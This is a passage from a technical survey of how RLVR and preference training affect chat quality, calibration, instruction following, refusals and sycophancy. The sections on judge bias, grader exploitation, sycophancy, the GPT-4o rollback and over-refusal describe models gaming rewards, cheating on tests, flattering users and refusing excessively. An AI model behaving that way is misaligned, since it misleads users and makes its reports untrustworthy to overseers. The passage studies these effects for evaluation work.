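$$w_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2a - 1)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With a judge accuracy of $a = 0.539$, a true win rate of 60% is measured as 50.8%. Detecting that difference would take about 32,000 comparisons, compared with about 190 for a perfect judge. At the best English accuracy, 81.8%, the measured rate is 56.4% and about 480 comparisons are enough. A report that RLVR "did not change" a model's stories is therefore weak evidence unless the judge's agreement with readers is known. Chat answers are probably easier to judge than stories because they also differ in accuracy and completeness.

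### When the judge resembles the training reward

The formula assumes the judge's mistakes favour neither checkpoint, but preference optimisation can break that assumption. It trains a model towards whatever its reward model scores highly, including features readers don't value, and a judge with similar biases will count those features as quality. An RLVR model has had no such training, so the comparison favours the preference-optimised model even if readers would like both equally.

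Bhaskar and colleagues showed how fast a model can adapt to a reward's quirks. When they added a reward bonus for any response containing the word "absolutely", the share of responses with the word rose from at most 3% to about 95% within 100 steps. A judge with the same quirk would have recorded a large improvement. With the normal reward, training made answers about 170 words longer. Answers also contained self-praise more often, with phrases such as "Here is a comprehensive response", and more of them ended with an offer of further help.

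DeepSeek-R1's final stage has a similar problem. Its helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 response pairs that DeepSeek-V3 had judged using ArenaHard's prompt format. GPT-4 judged the final evaluation, but R1 had already been trained to score well with a judge given that kind of prompt. Some of its 16.7-point gain on ArenaHard may therefore not reflect an improvement that readers would notice.

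Judges can also disagree about whether a model got better or worse. Li, Pang and Yu measured their gains with ArmoRM, the reward model they had trained against. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained their Llama checkpoint with ArmoRM, its AlpacaEval score rose by 13.6 points, but its WildBench score fell by 4.3 and its creative writing score by 11.8.

A fair comparison between an RLVR model and a preference-optimised one should use a judge that comes from a different developer than the reward model and its preference data, and that follows different instructions. It also helps to have the training reward model judge the same pairs of answers. If it favours the preference-optimised model much more often than the independent judge does, that model has probably learned some of the reward model's quirks. People should then rate a few hundred of the pairs without knowing which model wrote which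 answer. Bhaskar and colleagues' human ranking included no mathematics-trained model, so it can't confirm the large gap between chat training and RLVR in their automated scores.

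## Checking factual accuracy, instruction following and safety behaviour

A judge comparing two fluent answers can easily miss an invented date or a broken word limit, and ordinary chat benchmarks contain few harmful requests, so factual accuracy, instruction following and safety need separate tests. In before-and-after experiments, RLVR on problems with known answers made models attempt unanswerable questions and made their confidence a less reliable guide to whether they were right. Its effects on instruction following and safety depended more on what the verifier checked and whether the model could exploit it.

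### Why a binary reward favours guessing

If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a model that is 20% sure of an answer earns 0.2 on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Guessing earns more on average whenever the model has any chance of being right, and the same when it has none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about benchmarks, and reports that nine of the ten it reviewed are graded this way. An RLVR reward of the same form creates the same incentive during training.

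A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average, which beats the zero for "I don't know" only if

$$p > t, \qquad \text{where } \lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of $t = 50\%$, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. Guessing then has an expected score of $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ for the model that is 20% sure, so it should decline to answer. Thresholds of 75% and 90% need penalties of 3 and 9.

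GRPO passes this incentive on through its advantages. Suppose that one of eight responses is right, four are wrong and three say "I don't know". With a binary reward, the right answer has an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven responses have −0.38. The five attempted answers average +0.23, so training favours guessing. If wrong answers earn −1 instead of 0, the attempted answers average −0.32 and the "I don't know" responses get +0.54. *TruthRL* (2025) proposes a three-level reward of this kind. It also notes that when a group contains only wrong answers and "I don't know" responses, a binary reward gives them all an advantage of zero, so training favours neither.

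### Questions that have no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four Qwen and Llama models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems, using an answer-matching reward. They tested the models on 600 word problems that could not be solved from the information given, and instructed them to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so on 30% of the problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models did so on 1% or less after training. The test counted only that exact phrase, so a response that explained in other words what was missing counted as a failure.

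The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on the word problems from 8% to 85%, while its GSM8K accuracy fell from 90% to 85%. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reached a refusal rate of only 4% and didn't learn to decline until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable.

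The habit of replying "I don't know" also spread beyond mathematics. On SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of such replies rose from 9% to 99%. The 99% may partly reflect excessive caution, since a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%, and Shi and colleagues tested no answerable questions outside mathematics.

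### Confidence after RLVR

Two measures describe how a model's confidence relates to its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell them apart.

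In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs to create uncertainty. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. Both teams compared ordinary RLVR with RLCR, a method from the first paper that also rewards accurate statements of confidence. In the results below, the models stated their confidence as a number.

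| Test | Measure | Before | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, the training task | Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| | ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| | AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets, same models | Accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| | ECE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| | AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Five mathematics sets, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | 46.4% | 57.4% | 56.5% |
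| | ECE | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| | AUROC | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

RLVR reduced calibration error on the kind of task used in training, because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already too high. On the six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and the error grew. The RLVR model's accuracies were 63.0% and 53.9%, and its calibration errors of 0.37 and 0.46 are what it would get if its stated confidence were always 100%. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell in all three comparisons. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports that GRPO-style training worsens this separation.

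Whether RLVR makes overconfidence worse depends on how researchers measure it. Ma and colleagues report that average confidence on a competition test rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They also report that a measure restricted to overconfident answers rose from 0.312 to 0.362 when based on the models' token probabilities, but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 when based on the confidence the models stated. AUROC fell in both cases, so there is better support for the finding that confidence became less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

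Other training stages can change calibration too. For Qwen2.5-14B, Tu and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.598 in the instruction-tuned model, 0.692 after SFT on reasoning traces and 0.684 in a model trained with reinforcement learning. The error fell from 0.496 in DeepSeek-V3 to 0.317 in DeepSeek-R1, which went through several training stages.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

RLCR asks the model for an answer $y$ and a confidence $q$, and scores both:

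$$R = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ correct}] - \big(q - \mathbb{1}[y \text{ correct}]\big)^2$$

A model with a 20% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.04 if it states 20% confidence and −0.6 if it states 100%. With a probability $p$ of being right, it does best by stating $q = p$, which earns $p^2$ on average, so answers that are more likely to be right still earn more. Rewarding calibration alone would not favour accuracy, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that other scoring rules can replace the squared term if their values are bounded. A logarithmic score is unbounded, and under it the model with a 20% chance of being right would average −0.30 if it stated 20% confidence, but 0 if it gave an answer certain to be wrong and stated zero confidence.

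The two papers disagree on whether RLCR reduces accuracy. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss. Ma and colleagues report a fall from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME 2024, but that test has only 30 questions, and the average loss over their five test sets was 0.9 points. Their method applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and a separate confidence reward only to the stated confidence. The target for the stated confidence combines the response's correctness with the accuracy of its group. If the two are weighted equally and two of eight responses are right, the target is 62.5% for a right answer and 12.5% for a wrong one. This version reached 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128.

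A developer can test a checkpoint by mixing answerable and unanswerable questions on the same subjects and counting right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" responses separately. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold and the matching penalty for wrong answers in the prompt. As the threshold rises, the model should answer fewer questions and get a smaller share of those it answers wrong. These tests use short factual questions. For a biography or a piece of advice, someone has to check the individual claims and report how many the model made, because a model can also make fewer errors by saying less.

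### Instruction following

Checking a model's final answer against a reference doesn't test whether the response keeps to a word limit or follows most other instructions about form, and most mathematics prompts don't include such instructions. So if training on these prompts changes how the model follows them in other tasks, the change must come from updates to parameters that the tasks share.

Tu and colleagues cite several studies in which models followed instructions less well after training that emphasised long reasoning or rewarded only a checkable result. The problem was worst in long outputs. Tu and colleagues add that reasoning-heavy SFT and RLHF have similar side effects, so the pattern isn't specific to verifiable rewards. Instruction following also got worse in the experiment on unanswerable problems, where the models were explicitly told to write "I don't know" but did so less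 often after RLVR.

Longer answers alone can explain part of a decline in instruction following. Suppose a user bans a certain word, and the model has a 2% chance of using it in any 1,000 tokens. A 1,000-token answer will break the rule 2% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer almost 10% of the time. Comparing checkpoints on answers of similar length separates this effect from the model actually getting worse at following instructions.

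In contrast, the evidence suggests that RLVR improves instruction following when the verifier checks the constraints themselves. Tu and colleagues report that work with IFBench, which has 58 kinds of constraint, found that models overfit to familiar constraints but that RLVR can improve their handling of new ones. In the Olmo 3 runs, reinforcement learning on a mixture that included verified constraints raised scores on both IFEval and IFBench, while DPO slightly lowered the IFEval score. RLVR therefore seems to make models better at following the kinds of instruction it rewards and, to some extent, related ones, but it does not ensure that they follow other kinds.

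A test of instruction following should include kinds of constraint the model wasn't trained on and check the final answer, not the reasoning trace, against them. A judge or a reader should also confirm that the response does what the user asked. Otherwise, a response like the Tülu 3 model's, which contained only "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5", would pass.

### Refusing harmful requests

The main evidence that RLVR leaves refusals intact comes from an Amazon study. Cho, Song and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), compared Qwen2.5 models before and after RLVR on mathematics or code, along with two models that had learned reasoning through SFT. They used five sets of harmful requests:

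- 178 requests for hate speech (I-CoNa)
- 40 prompts on divisive topics such as immigration (I-Controversial)
- 100 requests that threaten physical safety (I-PhysicalSafety)
- 100 questions about causing harm (Q-Harm)
- 1,000 varied harmful prompts (I-BeaverTails)

One trained classifier gave each response a harmfulness score from 0 to 4, and another decided whether it was harmful. Averaged over all RLVR runs, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 points. For the SFT models, it rose by 24.8 points. Combining the published rates for the five sets shows how much the individual runs differed:

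| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
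| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker-32B) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1-32B) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average improvement comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful responses to most of the requests before training. In the other four RLVR runs, the share of harmful responses rose by 0.7 to 4.0 points. The rise for the 32B model is more than three standard errors if its two sets of responses are independent. RLVR did far less damage to safety than SFT, but "preserved" slightly overstates the result for the models that already refused most requests.

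The 32B comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of how much the model learned. RLVR raised that model's score on AIME 2024 from 13.3% to 16.7%, whereas the SFT models reached 53.3% and 60.0%. A run that changes a model's mathematical performance so little would probably not change its refusals much either. The study has no preference-optimised models, so it can't be used to rank RLVR against DPO or RLHF.

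Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect stable refusals. They assume that a response follows one of a finite number of paths $r$, each with a fixed chance of success $g(r)$ and a fixed chance of being safe $s(r)$. Under the exact solution of the objective with a KL penalty, the change in the safety rate for a prompt is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(s(R),\, e^{g(R)/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{g(R)/\beta}\big]}$$

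If success and safety are statistically independent, their covariance is zero and the safety rate stays the same. They are always independent when no response to a harmful prompt can earn a reward. But the formula treats each prompt separately, while a real network uses the same parameters for mathematics and for harmful requests. The theorem therefore rules out a direct incentive to comply with harmful requests, but training on mathematics could still increase compliance as a side effect.

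Without independence, the paper's upper limit on the change in a safety rate is the square root of the $\chi^2$ divergence, another measure of distance from the starting model. This limit can be too loose to be useful. If a model solves a problem 25% of the time and training removes all its wrong answers, the limit is 1.73, but a safety rate can't change by more than 1.

The benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Developers should also test harmless requests that sound dangerous, as well as sustained attempts to get round a refusal, which the benchmarks leave out. Tu and colleagues cite work in which such attacks on reasoning models succeeded more often with more attempts, and in which longer reasoning traces revealed more private information from the prompt. A model may also write out harmful details in its trace before refusing,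 so the trace needs its own check whenever users can see it.

### When a model learns to exploit its grader

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to exploit faulty graders in training also misbehaved in situations unrelated to the tasks it had cheated on. These graders rewarded cheating, whereas the model in the Amazon runs earned its reward by solving problems, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

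The same algorithm can increase or reduce cheating, depending on whether the tests catch it. Suppose 5% of a model's answers to coding tasks try to trick the tests and the rest are honest attempts, of which 20% work. If every trick succeeds, 24% of all answers pass, and keeping only those raises the share of tricks from 5% to 21%. Further training can raise it again. If the tests catch every trick, the share falls to zero.

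In the terms of the Amazon theorem, success and good conduct are no longer independent, because the cheating responses are the successful ones. This explains why cheating increases on coding tasks, but not why other misconduct follows. A plausible explanation is that the model represents cheating on a test and other dishonesty in similar ways, so an update that strengthens one also strengthens the other. If so, opening an answer with "Certainly" to satisfy a faulty check should be less dangerous than cheating on a test, because it has little in common with deception.

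Finding no problems in one training run is weak evidence that another run with weaker graders has none. A developer can read a sample of the highest-reward responses throughout training and, if they contain cheating, compare safety test results from before and after the cheating became common. Those tests should include tasks in which the model uses tools as well as ordinary chat.

### Sycophancy under preference rewards

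Preference optimisation can also reward inaccurate answers, because the people or models that judge them can make mistakes or favour flattery. This can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or praise them at the expense of accuracy. If labellers choose the agreeable answer slightly too often, the reward model learns that preference, and optimisation at the usual KL coefficients can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written answer that matched the user's view over a correct one.

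In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. In an early assessment, the company said the changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An answer-matching verifier gives no reward for agreeing with the user. If the user suggests that the baker has 35 rolls left when the correct answer is 25, only 25 earns the reward. RLVR should therefore create less pressure towards sycophancy than preference rewards, at least on checkable questions. This is a prediction based on how the rewards work, not a measured result, and RLVR may not remove sycophancy already present in a DPO checkpoint.

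The comparison is less one-sided for factual accuracy more generally. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) asserts that RLHF rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. But Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Damani and colleagues also cite a study in which RLHF models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

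A developer can compare sycophancy before and after a training stage by asking each question three times: with no opinion from the user, with a wrong suggestion and with a right one. If accuracy falls only after the wrong suggestion, the model is deferring to the user. If the model ignores right suggestions as well as wrong ones, it has become stubborn, which is a different fault. Advice has no answer key, so the developer can instead present the same plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare how much the model criticises it.

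## Correcting side effects with preference, reference and rubric rewards

When a side effect of RLVR appears in text that no reward covers, developers can try to correct it by rewarding that text. They can add a preference stage after RLVR, combine preference and verifiable rewards in one run, or build a reward for open-ended prompts that is easier to check. All three methods have raised chat scores in published experiments. But each relies at some point on a judgement about what makes a good answer, and a model can learn to exploit that judgement.

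### A preference stage after reasoning training

A preference stage added after RLVR leaves the RLVR run unchanged. It needs prompts like those users send, and either a reward model or a dataset of preference pairs. Its main weakness is that it doesn't check correctness, so accuracy can fall while the reward rises.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, applied RLHF to a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Training on about 20,000 varied prompts, including role-play and creative writing, raised its AlpacaEval score from 15.5 to 28.8, its creative writing score from 55.6 to 69.5 and its IFEval score from 72.6 to 75.4. Training on prompts from preference datasets instead raised the creative writing score to only 63.8 and lowered the IFEval score to 67.3. An 8-billion-parameter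 Llama model gained almost nothing on average from the varied prompts, and its score on a second instruction-following test fell from 71.6 to 64.2.

Bhaskar and colleagues found smaller gains when they used a preference reward to train OpenThinker2-7B, another model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, on chat. Its WildBench score rose from 15.8 to 21.7 and its creative writing score from 68.4 to 68.8. A preference stage can therefore improve a reasoning model's chat, but its effect on instruction following depends on the prompts and the starting model. Both experiments used models that had learned reasoning through SFT, so they are only indirect evidence about a preference stage after RLVR. They also do not show how much mathematical ability models lose in such a stage.

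### Model-rewarded thinking

Reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), the main method in Bhaskar and colleagues' paper, keeps the long reasoning trace of RLVR and replaces the verifier with a preference-trained reward model:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,\,y)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\; r(x, y)\Big]$$

The reward $r$ depends on the answer $y$ but not on the trace $z$. The PPO and GRPO runs also used a small KL coefficient of 0.001.

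Training began with SFT on about 6,000 examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each, and the traces were simulated because the model's real reasoning is not accessible. GRPO then used 7,560 prompts, mostly from real conversations, with eight responses to each. To measure what the reasoning contributed, the team also trained a comparison model for every RLMT model. It learned from the same SFT answers without the traces, then went through the same reinforcement learning without writing a trace.

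| Starting model | | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative writing | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Without reasoning | 33.2 | 46.7 | 84.2 | 36.8 |
| | With reasoning | 38.1 | 52.3 | 80.9 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Without reasoning | 42.0 | 45.6 | 83.6 | 61.2 |
| | With reasoning | 50.4 | 58.7 | 84.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Without reasoning | 28.9 | 51.0 | 60.9 | 38.4 |
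| | With reasoning | 31.0 | 54.0 | 65.7 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Without reasoning | 37.4 | 41.6 | 72.6 | 63.0 |
| | With reasoning | 46.3 | 50.5 | 75.6 | 60.1 |

Each pair of rows compares two finished models, not one model before and after training. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version with reasoning scored 8.4 points higher on WildBench than the version without it, and almost no higher in creative writing. Training with the preference reward added much more. After SFT and before GRPO, the version without reasoning scored 12.1 on WildBench and the version with it scored 14.3. GRPO then added 29.9 and 36.1 points, respectively. A developer who only wants better chat can get most of the gain from a model that answers directly.

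Reasoning doesn't seem to lower creative writing scores in general. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 84.2 without reasoning to 80.9 with it, but with PPO it rose from 71.3 to 81.9.

Instruction following declined more consistently. In the RLMT run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, IFEval fell from 72.3 after SFT to 57.1 after GRPO. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which has difficulty judging whether a response obeyed an instruction such as "do not use commas". A version of DPO trained on the model's own responses lowered IFEval less, to 69.3, but scored only 29.7 on WildBench.

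The results also depend on the reward model and the prompts. With Skywork-V2, a newer version of the reward model in the main runs, Llama-3.1-8B did better on WildBench, at 40.9. But its score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61.1 after SFT to 47.7, whereas with the older version it was 61.7. This drop is a clear exception to Bhaskar and colleagues' claim that a strong reward model can maintain performance outside chat. When the team replaced the conversation prompts with a random sample of the Tülu 3 data, which contains many mathematics prompts and attempts to get round safety training, the WildBench score fell from 38.1 to 22.2.

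RLMT makes no claim to verify anything. Its reward is a learned opinion of the final answer, as in RLHF.

### Checking against reference answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR), which *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* introduces, replaces the reward model with programs that compare a response with reference answers. Before training, GPT-4o-mini writes the references, lists the key points that a response should cover and picks out keywords for each. During training, a program finds the keywords in the response and scores their order:

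$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\mathrm{len}\big(\mathrm{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)\big)}{\max\big(\mathrm{len}(K_z^m),\, \mathrm{len}(K_y^m)\big)}$$

$M$ is the number of key points. $K_z^m$ and $K_y^m$ are the keyword sequences for point $m$ in the reference and the response. LCS is their longest common subsequence, the longest list of keywords that appears in both in the same order.

Suppose a user asks a model to explain to a ten-year-old why we can't divide by zero, and the reference uses the keywords "share", "friends", "zero" and "no answer", in that order. A response that only swaps "share" and "friends" matches three of the four in order and scores 0.75. A response that has all four in order but then repeats "zero" four more times scores 4/8, or 0.5. This penalty for padding is necessary, because when the researchers rewarded the proportion of keywords present instead, the model wrote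 very long answers to include them all, and its average on open-ended benchmarks was 17.8 instead of 31.1.

The other half of the reward covers style. GPT-4o-mini writes short Python functions that test features such as length and formatting, and gives each one a weight. The final reward is the average of the content and style scores.

On five open-ended benchmarks, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 31.1 after RLVRR and 28.8 after GRPO with a reward model. About three-quarters of that advantage came from IFEval and FollowBench, which both test instruction following, while the AlpacaEval score was only 1.3 points higher. This is consistent with a reward that checks length and format. SFT on ten times as many examples reached 30.5, so the paper's claim that RLVRR "substantially" outperforms SFT is generous for this model. However, preparing the data for RLVRR cost only about $21 in API fees, and each training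 step took only 0.7% longer than with random rewards, compared with 8.3% longer for the reward model.

The researchers also report that RLVRR does not reduce diversity. They sampled five responses per prompt and measured Self-BLEU, the overlap in word sequences among the responses (lower means more varied). RLVRR scored 24.0, the reward model run 23.9 and the developer's own instruction-tuned model 23.7. RLVRR's responses therefore shared about as much phrasing as those of the other two models, but training may have reduced variety in those models too. Self-BLEU also would not detect that five frog stories had the same plot if they were worded differently.

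RLVRR's reward is verifiable in the narrow sense that anyone can rerun its checks and get the same score. The checks measure how closely a response resembles answers that one language model wrote, on points that the same model chose. This is reasonable for an explanation that has to cover certain facts, but a good story with a different plot can score low, as it would under a BLEU reward.

### Comparing responses with each other

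Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, describe an RL-Zero run for creative writing at Alibaba. They first trained a judge that reads two responses, writes principles for that particular request, criticises both responses and scores each from 0 to 10. They trained the judge with RLVR, using a program that rewarded it when it gave the higher score to the response marked as better in the preference data.

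They then trained Qwen3-32B-Base to write. For each prompt, the algorithm draws a group of responses and picks one at random as a temporary reference, so the reference improves as the model does. The judge compares every response with the reference. Responses that win get an advantage of +1, and the rest get −1. If nearly all the responses win or nearly all lose, the algorithm discards the group.

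The method is meant to prevent what happened in a parallel run that used an ordinary reward model with GRPO. That model's responses degenerated into largely unreadable gibberish, yet it got the highest score of any model on the public benchmark WritingBench, 8.87, compared with 8.29 for Writing-Zero. On the team's own test set, scored by a separate reward model, Writing-Zero led by 3.84 to 2.83. On average, 22% of a response from the reward model run was text justifying how well it met the request, compared with 4% for Writing-Zero.

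The pairwise judge agreed with the team's preference labels on only 57.5% of creative writing pairs and 54.8% of everyday ones, while the ordinary reward model agreed on 64.7% and 62.8%. Evidently, a less accurate judge can be a better training signal if it is harder to exploit. But the two runs also used different algorithms, so the gain may not come from pairwise judging alone.

Human readers compared the pairwise-trained model with the SFT checkpoint it started from. In 166 comparisons, they preferred the trained model 47 times and the checkpoint 13 times, and called 106 ties. When they compared the pairwise-trained model with the version trained with the ordinary reward model, they preferred the pairwise-trained model 28 times and the other version 18 times, with 120 ties. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large almost one time in five.

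The rewards of +1 and −1 record a judge's opinion, even though they look like a verifier's output. A program verified only the judge's agreement with earlier preferences.

### Turning preferences into multiple-choice questions

Zhang and colleagues' main method changes the task instead of the reward. The model receives a request and two existing responses in random order, reasons about them, and answers A or B. A program compares the letter with the preference label. The researchers made about 20,000 such questions from existing preference datasets.

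A model trained only on these questions produced very short responses, because a single letter was enough to earn the reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore added an ordinary preference reward on 5% of a set of general prompts, with a weight of 0.1.

| Average of seven open-ended benchmarks | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 32.7 | 29.0 | 35.4 |
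| RLHF | 37.5 | 29.0 | 37.9 |
| Multiple choice with a small preference reward | 40.8 | 31.3 | 38.4 |

DPO on the same preference pairs raised the first model only to 33.8, so the gain didn't come simply from access to the labels. The researchers suggest that learning to tell good responses from bad ones also helps the model write them. The results fit this, but the main comparisons have no run with only the small preference reward, so it is unclear how much the multiple-choice questions contributed. The small gain over RLHF for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct suggests that the method works best on models that already reason at length.

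Because the letter match is exact, the reward is formally as verifiable as an answer check in mathematics. But the answer key comes from preference labels, so if annotators or judge models favoured long or flattering responses, the letters marked correct will reflect that bias.

### Changing the rubric during training

A rubric reward splits a judge's opinion into separate criteria, which makes it easier to inspect, but the model can exploit a fixed list of criteria. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. The models kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

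Their method therefore starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. A frozen copy of the starting model acts as the judge and compares every pair of responses in a group. With $k$ criteria active and $G$ responses, the reward for response $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m\,\frac{\text{wins}_i^{(m)}}{G-1}, \qquad w_k = \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad w_m = \tfrac{1}{2(k-1)} \text{ for } m<k$$

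where $\text{wins}_i^{(m)}$ is the number of other responses that it beats on criterion $m$. Suppose three criteria are active and there are eight frog stories. A story that beats six of the other seven on the newest criterion and three and two of them on the older ones earns $0.5 \times 6/7 + 0.25 \times 3/7 + 0.25 \times 2/7 = 0.61$. When only one criterion is active, its weight is 1.

The method relies on judging being easier than writing. To test this, the team had Qwen3 models write several stories and choose the best one. GPT-5.2 rated the chosen stories higher than single attempts, and the advantage grew with more stories and larger models.

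On FictionBench, a set of story prompts with GPT-5.2 as the judge, Qwen3-4B beat its starting version 73.9% of the time after training with both the curriculum and pairwise comparison, and 57.5% after training with a fixed rubric and absolute scores. Pairwise comparison without the curriculum reached 69.6%, and the curriculum with absolute scores reached 55.7%, so most of the gain in fiction came from comparing stories in pairs. The curriculum mattered more on HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions. There, the full method gained 14.6% over the starting model, and the curriculum with absolute scores gained 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the criteria, since "lists all side effects" is easier to score on its own than "has a clear plot".

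The fixed rubric also produced faults like those people associate with RLVR. The model repeated phrases, and some stories contained stray non-English tokens. The model's average uncertainty about the next token fell to 73% of its starting level, compared with 93% under the curriculum. Adding a KL penalty to the curriculum reduced the FictionBench win rate to 50.5%, no better than the untrained model.

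Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the curriculum model to the starting model 70.5% of the time. This human test is much larger than the one by Jia and colleagues, but it doesn't show whether the curriculum works better than other rubric training, because the annotators saw no stories from the fixed-rubric model. The method needs many judgements, because eight responses form 28 pairs. With 13 active criteria, that makes 364 judgements per prompt, and doubling the group to 16 responses raises the number to 1,560. Someone also has to write the criteria and put them in order.

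Nothing in this reward is verified. It is the starting model's own opinion, broken into parts and made harder to exploit.

### Two rewards in one run

A mixed run needs a verifier for some prompts and a reward for the others. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* compares several mixtures on Qwen2.5-3B, each with 10,000 training prompts:

| Training | Six mathematics tests | Five open-ended tests |
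|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| Mathematics with answer checks | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| Open-ended prompts with RLVRR | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| Half mathematics with answer checks, half open-ended with a reward model | 50.4 | 28.2 |
| Half mathematics with answer checks, half open-ended with RLVRR | 51.9 | 30.7 |

The mixture with RLVRR kept the full average gain in mathematics and nearly all of the open-ended gain. The mixture with a reward model lost 1.5 points in mathematics, and its open-ended score was 0.6 below a run with the reward model alone. These are small differences between runs of one small model, but the results agree with the Llama experiment, in which a mixture of mathematics and chat kept most of both gains.

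In these runs, each prompt had only one kind of reward, so no response could make up for a wrong answer by pleasing a judge. That becomes possible when a developer adds both rewards to the same response. Suppose the verifier gives $v = 1$ for a correct answer to the question about the baker's rolls and 0 for a wrong one. A judge gives a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for helpfulness, and the reward is

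$$R_{\text{mixed}} = 0.3\,v + 0.7\,s$$

A gated reward counts the judge's score only if the answer is correct:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = v\,(0.3 + 0.7\,s)$$

For a group of four responses, the rewards and the resulting GRPO advantages are:

| Response | $v$ | $s$ | Mixed reward | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "25", with no explanation | 1 | 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.51 | +0.54 |
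| A warm, detailed explanation that ends in 35 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.63 | +0.47 | 0 | −0.96 |
| A clear explanation that ends in 25 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.79 | +1.14 | 0.79 | +1.37 |
| "35", with no explanation | 0 | 0.2 | 0.14 | −1.58 | 0 | −0.96 |

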